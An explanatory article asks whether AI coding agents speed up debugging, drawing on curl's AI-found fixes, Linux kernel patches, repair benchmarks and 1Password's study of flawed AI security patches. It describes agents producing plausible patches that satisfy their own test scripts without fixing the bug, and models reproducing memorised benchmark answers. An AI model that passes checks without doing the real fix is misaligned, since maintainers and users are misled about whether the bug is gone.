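# Can AI coding agents speed up debugging? Evidence on bug fixes, ignored errors and productivity

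## What is debugging, and what does it mean for code to ignore an error?

Debugging means finding the fault, or bug, that makes a computer program work incorrectly and changing the program to fix it. For decades people did this almost entirely by hand, reading the code and watching it run, but coding agents now do part of the work. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files and running commands and tests, until it judges a task done. Whether agents speed up debugging depends on how many of the bugs they find are real, how many of their fixes are correct, how many of those fixes people accept and keep, and how much human time the process takes.

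Error-handling bugs appear repeatedly in the evidence. Programs constantly attempt operations that may fail, such as opening a file or requesting data from another computer. Error handling is the code that decides what happens when such an operation fails. An ignored error is a failure signal that reaches a program but that the code does not check or act on.

### From a complaint to a merged fix

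Suppose a customer changes her address in an online shop's app and the app confirms the change, but a parcel still goes to her old address. She complains, and a developer tries to reproduce the bug, which means making it happen again on purpose. The developer then locates the few lines of code that caused it, among what may be hundreds of thousands, and explains how they led to the wrong result. Finally, the developer changes the code and tests it to check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

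In most shared projects, the developer then submits the change as a pull request, which lets others review it before it enters the project. A continuous integration (CI) system automatically builds the program with the proposed change and runs the project's tests. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or refuse changes, reads the pull request, often asks for alterations, and either merges it into the project's code or turns it down.

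In principle, an agent can save time at every step before review. It can search code for suspicious patterns before any customer complains, write a small test that reproduces the fault, suggest an explanation, draft the change and run the tests. Review is harder to speed up because its purpose is to have someone other than the author judge the change. AI tools can comment on a pull request, but where a maintainer still decides whether to accept it, drafting changes faster gives that maintainer more to read.

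How much time an AI agent can save depends on how developers spend their time when debugging. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, watched seven professional developers at work and analysed recordings of five more who stream their programming. Together, these sessions covered 17 debugging tasks in about 11 hours. They left out recordings in which AI did most of the debugging, so the figures describe human work. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the bug, 57% working to understand it, 13% writing the fix and 18% checking the fix. An agent that wrote every change instantly and correctly, but did nothing else, would have saved them about an eighth of their time. One developer spent almost two and a half hours on a deadlock (parts of a program stuck waiting for each other), including 52 minutes searching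 for the change that had introduced the bug, then learned that the latest version already contained a fix.

The sample was only twelve people, and the timing did not include review or merging, but other work has similar results. In *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, Hirsch and Hofer (2021) asked 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed, and the responses indicated that locating a bug was harder than reproducing or fixing it. Locating a bug and explaining it are also separate skills. In an experiment by Böhme and colleagues, reviewed in *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), developers pointed to the faulty lines, explained the error and wrote a patch as three distinct tasks. Their explanations largely agreed, which suggests that a diagnosis can be right or wrong, whoever or whatever produces it.

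Bugs also vary widely in how long they take to debug. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021) analyzed 30 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professionals. Most debugging episodes lasted less than a few minutes, but the long ones, a few of which ran past 100 minutes, took up most of the debugging time. An agent that fixed only the quick bugs could therefore fix most bugs without reducing most of the time spent debugging.

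### One request, three versions

The shop's app has a function, a named piece of code, that sends the new address to the shop's server. Here is an invented first version in JavaScript, the main language of web pages:

```
async function saveAddress(address) {
  await fetch("/address", { method: "PUT", body: address });
  showMessage("Address saved");
}
```

The `fetch` command sends the request, and the next line displays a message without checking the outcome. If the server is overloaded and replies with an error code, the customer still sees "Address saved". The program keeps running, though beginners often expect it to stop at that point. According to MDN's *Window* reference, part of a standard manual for web developers, `fetch` fails by itself only when the request cannot go through, for instance because the network is down. A reply with a 404 or 504 error does not make it fail, so the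 code has to check the status.

The second version does inspect it:

```
async function saveAddress(address) {
  try {
    const reply = await fetch("/address", { method: "PUT", body: address });
    if (!reply.ok) throw new Error("status " + reply.status);
  } catch (error) {
    // nothing here
  }
  showMessage("Address saved");
}
```

The `try` and `catch` lines mean "attempt this, and if it fails, do that instead". Here the `catch` block is empty, so the code does nothing about a failure. Programmers call this a swallowed error, meaning that the code catches the failure and discards it without reporting it. For the customer, this version is slightly worse than the first. If her phone had no connection, the first version would have stopped before the message appeared, and she might have wondered why. This version shows her "Address saved" whatever happens.

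The third version tries up to three times, keeps a record of each failure and admits defeat if none of the attempts works:

```
async function saveAddress(address) {
  for (let attempt = 1; attempt <= 3; attempt++) {
    if (attempt > 1) await pause(attempt);
    try {
      const reply = await fetch("/address", { method: "PUT", body: address });
      if (reply.ok) return showMessage("Address saved");
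      record("attempt " + attempt + ": status " + reply.status);
    } catch (error) {
      record("attempt " + attempt + ": " + error.message);
    }
  }
  showMessage("We could not save your address. Please try again later.");
}
```

A brief overload now passes without the customer noticing. During a longer one, the customer sees an accurate message, and the developers have a record of what went wrong.

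Both earlier versions end in a silent failure, in which something goes wrong but the program carries on as if it had succeeded. This makes each step of debugging harder. Nobody notices the bug until a parcel goes astray, perhaps weeks later. When the developer tries to reproduce it, the server is healthy and the address saves correctly. The symptom appears in the warehouse, far from the line of code that caused it, and no evidence of the original error remains. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a similar case under *CWE-252*, its entry for results that code never checks. A request for memory fails, and the cause might be an oversized request, too many requests at once or a slow leak, but without error handling nobody can tell which. Version two belongs under a separate entry, *CWE-390*, for code that detects an error and takes no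 action.

Something similar happened at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to score visitors as human or automated. According to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the file then exceeded a size limit, and the newer version of the software crashed and showed error pages. The older version showed no errors and gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people.

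The loud failure was not easy to diagnose either. The system kept recovering and failing again because only some copies of the file were bad at first, and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time, so the team suspected an attack. Engineers began investigating at 11:32, were confident by 13:37 that the file was to blame, and had a good copy in place worldwide at 14:30, so finding the cause took about twice as long as fixing it.

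### Why adding a check is not always a fix

One version of Cloudflare's software crashed when it received the bad file, and the other carried on with a made-up score. Both responses were wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan, proposed falling back to a tested set of default values and letting the traffic through, even though this would make bot detection somewhat less accurate. That suits a company whose customers need their sites to stay up, but it would be disastrous for a bank's login check to let everyone through when it breaks.

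The right response depends on the caller, meaning the code or person that asked for the operation. MITRE lists three options for code that receives an error: fix the problem and try again, tell the user and continue, or tell the user and shut down cleanly. The failing line alone does not show which to choose. Repeating the address request is harmless, because saving the same address twice changes nothing. But if the function had charged the customer's card, and the charge had gone through but the confirmation had been lost, version three might charge her three times. The Amazon Builders' Library guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* therefore treats operations with side effects as unsafe to retry unless their design guarantees that the effect happens only once.

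Retries can also overload a service that is already struggling. Amazon's guide gives the example of a request that passes through five layers of services, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom starts to fail under load, the attempts multiply to 243 times the normal traffic (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the database will probably never recover. This is why version three limits the number of attempts and pauses between them. It still falls short of Amazon's standard because it retries when the server has rejected the address as invalid, and another attempt will normally get the same reply.

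When an agent adds a missing check, the code looks improved, but the change may only replace one wrong response to an error with another. A check can hide the symptom and leave the cause of the bug in place, whereas a root-cause fix removes the cause.

### How much harm mishandled errors do

The best-known evidence predates AI agents by a decade. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or lost data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had signalled an error that need not have been fatal and the code had handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

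A quarter of the catastrophic failures, about 12 cases, came from ignoring the error. Yuan and colleagues counted a handler as ignoring an error if it only wrote a line in a log, the program's running record of events. In one case, a database was splitting a large table in two when the file system returned an error. The code logged "split failed" and then deleted the record of the old table, though the new ones did not exist. The data was lost, and the fix was to make the code retry. In all but one of the catastrophic cases involving errors, the developers had checked for the error, so the typical mistake is more like version two of the address function than version one.

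In another 8%, by contrast, the code caught too broad a class of errors and shut down the whole system over a temporary one. In a further 23%, the handler was so plainly wrong that running it once in a test would have exposed the fault. Google had a similar failure in June 2025, according to the official outage report quoted in Willison (2025). New code lacked proper error handling, and nobody ran the faulty path during the rollout. When a policy update arrived with blank fields, servers crashed repeatedly worldwide.

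The 2014 percentages need some care because Yuan and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not count the many errors that code handled correctly, and they studied one type of system. They also found that a unit test, a small automatic test of one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of all the failures. An explicit error message appeared in 76% of the failures, though typically among hundreds of log lines (the median was 824). These findings are relevant to agents because a machine can write small tests and read long logs, tasks that people often find tedious.

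### Bugs found, fixes proposed, fixes accepted, time saved

Yuan and colleagues also built a tool, Aspirator, that searched code for simple signs of mishandled errors, such as an empty `catch`. Across nine systems it produced 615 warnings, of which 121 were bugs, 379 were what the researchers called bad practices and 115 were false alarms. The number of bugs found is 121, or 500 if bad practices are included, so measures of the tool's success are easy to confuse. The researchers reported 171 cases to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception."

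Proposed fixes are counted separately, and Aspirator proposed none because it only flagged code. Developers had fixed 73 of the reported cases themselves and confirmed another 70 without fixing them.

The usual measure of how many of an agent's fixes are accepted is the merge rate, the share of its pull requests that maintainers merge into the project. The rate depends on whether it includes open requests. If an agent submits 100 pull requests and maintainers merge 50, refuse 20 and leave 30 open, the merge rate is 50% of all requests or 71% of those decided. Neither figure measures whether the merged fixes are correct, because a maintainer can accept a plausible patch, one that passes the available tests but may be wrong.

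Measuring time saved requires comparing people who work with the tool to people who work without it, and counting the hours spent on wrong proposals. If a maintainer takes 20 minutes to review each of ten agent-written fixes and finds one worth merging, the review takes 200 minutes for a bug the maintainer might have fixed by hand in an hour.

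## Have AI tools found errors that earlier code ignored in real projects?

AI tools have found code that ignores errors in real projects, including some bugs that people and older tools had missed for years. The best-documented cases come from curl, a free program for moving data over the internet that runs inside most phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, writes regularly about what AI tools report and how his team handles it, from the raw list of findings to the merged fixes. He does not count error-handling bugs separately.

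curl's code is in C, a language in which a function normally signals failure through the value it returns. By default, nothing forces the calling code to look at that value, so a programmer can ignore an error just by leaving out a line.

### Fifty fixes from one list

For much of 2025, AI mostly wasted the curl team's time, as people sent in chatbot-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. In May, Stenberg began banning anyone who submitted one. In September, though, Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher, started sending reports that turned out to be correct. He was trying out several AI code scanners, including ZeroPath, on open-source projects. In an interview for Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*, he said that he had hesitated to report anything to curl for fear of ending up in its "hall of shame". Stenberg then asked him for the whole unreviewed list and offered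 to sort it himself.

The list had over two hundred possible problems on it, which surprised the team because it already ran several conventional code analysers and fixed everything they flagged. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg suggests a main reason for the difference. A conventional analyser has to build the program first, and curl has too many possible builds, for different operating systems and add-on libraries, for anyone to check them all that way. The AI scanners read the source code directly, including parts that hardly any other tool had examined.

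Stenberg first reported 22 merged fixes. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison searched for the credit line the team had put on these changes and found 49 closed pull requests. Stenberg later reported about 50 merged fixes, roughly a quarter of the list, and none was critical. The rest of the list included some false alarms but also many minor issues that the team thought not worth changing or did not quite agree with.

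That quarter applies only to the first list. Rogers then sent two more, with 47 and 158 items, and a researcher at the security company Aisle sent about twenty, so the total passed four hundred while the team was still working through them. Fifty fixes is also a modest number for this project. Stenberg's announcement of the next release, *curl 8.17.0*, lists 448 bug fixes in 56 days. If all fifty went into that release, they made up about one in nine of its fixes.

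### Failure branches that tests rarely reach

Stenberg describes most of the findings as small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables, memory leaks in unusual situations and "return code confusions" (mix-ups over the values that functions return).

He prints one of the memory leaks in full, and it is an error-handling bug. When curl logs in to a server using Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network, it receives a security message that should be exactly four bytes long. curl unpacked the message into memory and correctly returned an error if the length was wrong. But it returned before reaching the line that released the memory, so every message of the wrong length left some memory in use. The fix is to release the memory before returning the error. The bug had been in the code for over a decade.

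Such bugs can last because tests seldom run the code that contains them, as with many of the faulty handlers that Yuan and colleagues studied. A test would need a server that sends a message of the wrong length to expose this leak. A tool that reads the code can follow the failure branch without causing the failure.

An incorrect code comment can also lead a tool to report a false bug. One scanner reported that a curl function would crash if the caller left out an optional argument. The argument was actually required, and the team corrected the comment above the function.

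In another case, Rogers reported a real flaw in curl's support for Kerberos file transfers. A second bug kept the feature from working at all, and evidently nobody had used it, so the team removed the feature.

Other repairs of this type have no documented link to AI. The release notes for curl 8.17.0 list a change to "always check" the return code of one internal networking function, but the one-line entry does not credit a person or tool with finding the problem. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, wrote that he was still looking for code that ignored an out-of-memory error and then asked for more memory. In one place he merged three memory requests into one and made the code stop at the first failure. This is an ignored error in the strict sense, and he credits no AI tool with finding it.

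### Later scans of curl

By May 2026, Stenberg estimated that AI tools had led to roughly 200 to 300 merged fixes over the previous eight to ten months. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) names Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security as the main sources. He says that probably a dozen or more of the findings were security flaws serious enough for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. He does not say how many findings his team had to read to arrive at those fixes.

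AI tools found far fewer errors when they searched only for security flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems looked for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. curl was one of the projects in the final in August 2025. Stenberg hoped the systems had also found real flaws, but months of sorting turned up none. The narrow search probably explains this, since Rogers's tools found dozens of ordinary bugs in much the same code a month later.

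Something similar happened with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 as dangerously good at finding security flaws and at first released only to selected organisations. Someone with access ran it on curl, and on 6 May the team received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours of checking, the team was left with one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that Mythos had not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms. Stenberg called the excitement around the model "primarily marketing", but he also pointed out that earlier tools had already taken the easier bugs, so a lower count from a later scan does not mean the later tool is worse.

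In late October 2026 curl joined OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. On 5 November the team received an email listing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict on the 45:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong. The proposed patch would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw that the report warned about.

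Of the 45 findings that the email called vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) were real problems, but the curl team counted only 5 (11%) as vulnerabilities. The second figure is low partly because the team had recently raised its threshold for vulnerabilities and now treats far-fetched cases as plain bugs. When Stenberg wrote, eleven of the reported bugs still had no fix, and nobody had looked at the 23 ordinary ones. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

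Stenberg adds that no user had ever run into most of these problems. People usually report a bug because curl did something unexpected, whereas the scanner's findings were more theoretical. Fixing them may prevent trouble later, but it doesn't speed up work on the bugs users are already complaining about. He was considering whether to stay in the programme.

The same scanner had already found a much more serious bug in curl's cleanup after failed uploads, which Luna Tong of Anthropic reported in September 2026. If the server cut an upload short in a certain way, curl shut the transfer down but kept an internal reference to it. The application was then notified of the failure and released the memory, but curl could still use that memory through the leftover reference. Stenberg rated the bug high severity and called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although he expected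 an attack to cause a crash at most in nearly every case. The team confirmed it within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out.

This was also a faulty error path, because the code handled the failure incompletely. For several years the team has been replacing such references with identifiers that curl looks up each time it needs them, which makes a leftover one much less dangerous. That addresses the cause of a whole family of bugs rather than patching a single case.

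The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Stenberg attributes 14 of them to errors that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented. There is no equivalent figure for error handling.

### A loop in the Linux kernel that always reported success

The clearest example of an ignored error comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, though there is no evidence that AI found it. On 10 May 2026, Nair (2026), in *accel/rocket*, proposed a seven-line change to the driver for an accelerator, a chip that takes over heavy calculations from the main processor. A program that wants to use the chip sends the driver a batch of jobs, and a function called `rocket_ioctl_submit` passes them on one at a time. Simplified, the original code did this:

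```
for each job in the batch:
    submit the job
report the result
```

Submitting a job can fail, and the submitting function returned an error code when it did. The loop discarded that code. Since nothing had recorded a problem by the end, the driver told the program that everything had worked, even if every job had failed. Nair's version keeps the code and acts on it:

```
for each job in the batch:
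    result = submit the job
    if result is an error, stop here
report the result
```

Six days later an automated reviewer, Claude Code Review Bot, approved the patch. It also checked code outside the changed lines and found that the function that submits a single job cleans up after itself when it fails, so stopping early leaves nothing behind. The new code also handled errors the way another loop in the same function did.

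The bot cautioned that if the third job in a batch fails, the first two still run and the program can't call them back. Whether that matters depends on what the program expects. The old code had the same limitation, so the patch is still an improvement. But the program now gets an error without a count of the jobs that got through. If it sent the whole batch again, the first two jobs could run twice, like the repeated card charge in the address example.

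The archived thread documents an AI bot reviewing a fix for an ignored error. Nair does not mention using AI to find the bug or write the patch, and the thread ends with the bot's review, without a maintainer's decision.

### How much AI contributes to kernel fixes

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, wrote on 8 November 2026 that AI fixes accounted for much of the latest release candidate, a roughly weekly test version of the next kernel. He added that in future "we can just take it for granted". He also passed on a claim that fixes to BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs in isolation, were now arriving faster than new bug reports. The claim came from Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on BPF. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), which quotes The Register, Torvalds thought the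 claim "sounds lovely if true" and that most other parts of the kernel had not got that far.

If Starovoitov is right, one part of a very large project has begun to reduce its backlog, which would be one of the more encouraging results in these cases. But "AI fixes" could mean bugs that AI found and people repaired, or repairs that AI wrote. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) notes that Torvalds did not identify the tools or the patches. Earlier remarks support both readings. In August he attributed the unusual size of another release candidate to fixes prompted by AI review, and TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reported that people were still writing those fixes. TechSpot covered an earlier complaint about trivial AI-detected issues arriving late in a release cycle. In that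 case AI had also written some of the fixes, which often added bulk without solving the underlying problem.

The size of a release also doesn't measure AI's share of it. Torvalds joked that AI was behind an unusually large Linux release candidate. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* counted 615 changes by 292 contributors in it but didn't break down who or what had written them.

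People have to read all these patches. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, announced in November that he would generally review only the areas he maintains. AI-generated patches had gone from appearing weekly to making up about half of what he saw in review.

### Checked reports that come with a fix

In 2026 Microsoft and its code-hosting site, GitHub, ran a pilot called Codename MDASH that aimed to send maintainers fewer and better reports. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the system the pilot was named after as more than 100 specialised AI agents that look for flaws, debate whether they are real and try to prove it. In a private test, the system had found all 21 flaws planted in a piece of software, with no false alarms.

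Real projects needed much more filtering. Wolf and Cochran report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, so fewer than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. The others were not all false alarms, as some were duplicates. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 explains in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that GitHub's security team removed these first, and that seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a solution before anyone contacted the project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 and released 14 of those fixes.

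The security company Trail of Bits keeps a running tally of a larger effort covering 70 open-source projects. Of the 2,036 potential bugs it had reported, 466 had a merged fix and 213 had a proposed fix awaiting a decision. The table shows these figures alongside those from curl.

| Source of findings | Sent to maintainers | Fixed when counted | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers's first list (curl, 2025) | over 200 | about 50 | about 25% |
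| OSS-Scanner, claimed vulnerabilities (curl, 2026) | 45 | 30 | 67% |
| MDASH pilot (6 projects, 2026) | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Trail of Bits (70 projects) | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

These shares cannot be used to rank the tools. Rogers's list was raw scanner output, while Microsoft's staff had already checked everything in the MDASH row. The MDASH share would be below 3% if it were calculated from the thousands of raw findings. The Trail of Bits total includes reports that maintainers rejected. The counts also stop at different points, and a bug still unfixed after ten days may be fixed within a month. These projects had either agreed to take part or had somebody willing to sort the findings. How often maintainers accept agent-written changes in general is a separate question that needs a much broader sample.

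All six projects in the pilot received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, and their maintainers' comments are consistent with Stenberg's experience. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that a checked report with a suggested solution was far more efficient to work from.

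That estimate, from one maintainer, is the closest any of these cases comes to measuring time saved. Nobody timed the work with and without the checked reports. Some of the work also shifted to the Microsoft researchers, who spent about two days per project on average checking the findings.

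## How does an agent repair a bug, and how often is the repair correct?

Most repair agents change the code, test the result and try again if the test fails. Researchers call this method generate-and-validate. Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, a set of programming tasks in Python, Java and C++, print the instructions they gave to SWE-agent, a widely used open-source agent. The steps are ones a human developer would recognise:

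1. Read the bug report and search the project for code that seems relevant.
2. Write a short script that reproduces the error, and run it to confirm that it fails.
3. Edit the source code.
4. Run the script again. If it still fails, go back to the code with the new output.
5. Think about unusual inputs and check that the fix handles them.

The agent stops when it judges the bug fixed or when it has spent its budget, which was $2 per task in OmniCode. The loop doesn't require it to explain the bug, so it can finish as soon as the script stops failing. In contrast, the professionals Li and Coblenz watched spent most of their debugging time understanding the fault.

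### How a patch can pass and still be wrong

Take the first version of the shop's address function, which never checked the server's reply. A customer complains that the app showed "Address saved" while the server was returning error 504. An agent writes a script with a fake server that always replies 504, sees the false message appear, and adds one line (the example is invented):

```
async function saveAddress(address) {
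  const reply = await fetch("/address", { method: "PUT", body: address });
  if (reply.status === 504) return;
  showMessage("Address saved");
}
```

The script now passes because the false "Address saved" message no longer appears after a 504 error. The customer sees nothing instead, so she has to guess whether the address was saved. After a 503 error, she still sees "Address saved". The patch is plausible because it passes the script, but it isn't correct. A correct patch would check for every unsuccessful reply and tell the customer about it.

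The agent's own script is a weak check because the agent bases it on the same understanding of the bug as the fix. The project's existing tests can show that the change broke something else, but, as in the curl cases, they seldom run the failure paths.

In OmniCode, Sonwane and colleagues measured how well agents write tests for a reported bug. A test counted only if it passed with the correct fix and failed with several wrong ones. The highest score across all models and languages was 25.0%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. Without the requirement to fail with the wrong fixes, the model would have scored 43.8%, so about two in five of its apparently good tests would have let a wrong fix through. Newer models probably write better tests, but any agent that checks its own work has this problem to some degree.

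### How repair benchmarks score an agent

Benchmarks deal with part of the problem by hiding the tests from the agent. The best known, SWE-bench, was released in 2023 and draws on bug reports and requests that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the original report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its patch has to pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that experts screened for fairness. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects.

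The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. Of these, 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible even for a capable person. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the name of a new function. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks, evidently from training. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

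OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation within months. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, since only about 70% are sound. Some tests reject correct fixes, and others accept incomplete ones. Human reviewers judged accepting incomplete fixes to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI's automated review found. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a separate audit by the company Datacurve, which found that SWE-Bench Pro's grader misgraded about a third of the attempts examined.

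Newer benchmarks use fresh or private tasks and stricter grading, and the best scores on them are lower:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 from public Python projects | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 in the public part | 80.3% (mid-2026) |
| DeepSWE | 113 written from scratch | 70% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) |
| Real-SWE | 10 from companies' private code | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
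| FrontierCode 2.0 | Written by maintainers of open-source projects | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

These percentages measure different things. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written checks of what the program does, so the agent can choose how to implement it. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers work such as billing and tax calculation, but its ten tasks are too few for a precise rate. All three newer benchmarks mix bug fixes with other work, so none of them gives a success rate for repairs alone.

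Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes closest to judging a patch as a maintainer would. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers spend over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for what they would merge. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted mark, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that the agent solved 45.5% of the tasks. Some criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part that the request does not mention, and the agent has to fix both. If the shop's app had a `savePhoneNumber` function with the same missing check as `saveAddress`, repairing only `saveAddress` would leave the second bug in place.

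### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from failed attempts, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) focused on attempts that passed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

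Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The reviewers rejected that half for reasons ranging from untidy code that ignored the project's conventions, to patches that broke something else, to patches that did not solve the reported problem. The share that was actually wrong is therefore probably smaller than the share rejected. However, the reviewers were lenient about missing tests, which METR told them to overlook. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and METR does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do.

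The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Sonwane and colleagues tested a similar process by giving SWE-agent a wrong patch with a written review of it. With the review, the agent solved 15 Java bugs that it had failed to solve from the bug report alone, but failed on 4 that it had solved before. For Python, it solved 22 more bugs but failed on 20 that it had solved before. The reviews were written by a language model that had seen the correct fix, which a maintainer would not normally have seen.

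### FLAWED: six hard security bugs

The most negative recent results come from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026), published by the new research team at 1Password, the password manager company. F.L.A.W.E.D stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The team asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging server ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

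Each model worked in three modes: producing a patch in a single attempt, producing one it could revise against an automatic check, and exploring freely. The researchers tested each mode with nine prompts per bug, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. They ran each combination 20 times, which gave 540 patches per model for each bug and 6,480 in all. They then set aside 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have searched for the official fix.

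A patch counted as a success if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input.
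- 49.3% left at least one way to exploit it.
- 2.3% fixed it and added a new vulnerability.
- 2.2% failed to fix it and added a new one.

The team had expected a success rate above 67%. The rate was 31% for patches from prompts with only correct information and 15% for patches from prompts with wrong information about the cause or the fix. This matters for ordinary debugging because users' reports often include a guess about what went wrong.

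More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often neutralised particular characters in the input, which may stop the example attack they had seen but not one written differently. A root-cause fix replaces the component with a restricted version that cannot run dangerous commands. Excluding the fragile patches leaves 17% of the total, according to 1Password.

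These grades are shaky because the two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a furious blog post about the study, highlights figures from later in the paper. The automatic grade agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The kernel maintainers' first official fix for the Linux bug contained a small counting error, which they corrected in the next change. Of 783 AI patches for that bug, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. The study therefore undercounts new flaws. It also doesn't compare the AI patches with human fixes, which can introduce flaws too, as the first Linux fix did.

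Each attempt cost $2.11 to $2.81, including automatic checks. At the average success rate, one clean patch would take about four attempts, or roughly $8 to $11. Someone would still have to work out which patch was clean, and 1Password did not measure the cost of that work.

### Are six hard security bugs typical?

The bugs in this study are not typical, and the researchers chose them partly for that reason. Every official fix had to involve several files, functions or paths through the code. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, one of the researchers explained that the bugs also had to be recent, so that the models could not have memorised the fixes, and serious enough that defenders in a hurry might turn to an AI model. These criteria suit a study of urgent security patches, but they mean that 26% can't be treated as the success rate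 for bugs in general.

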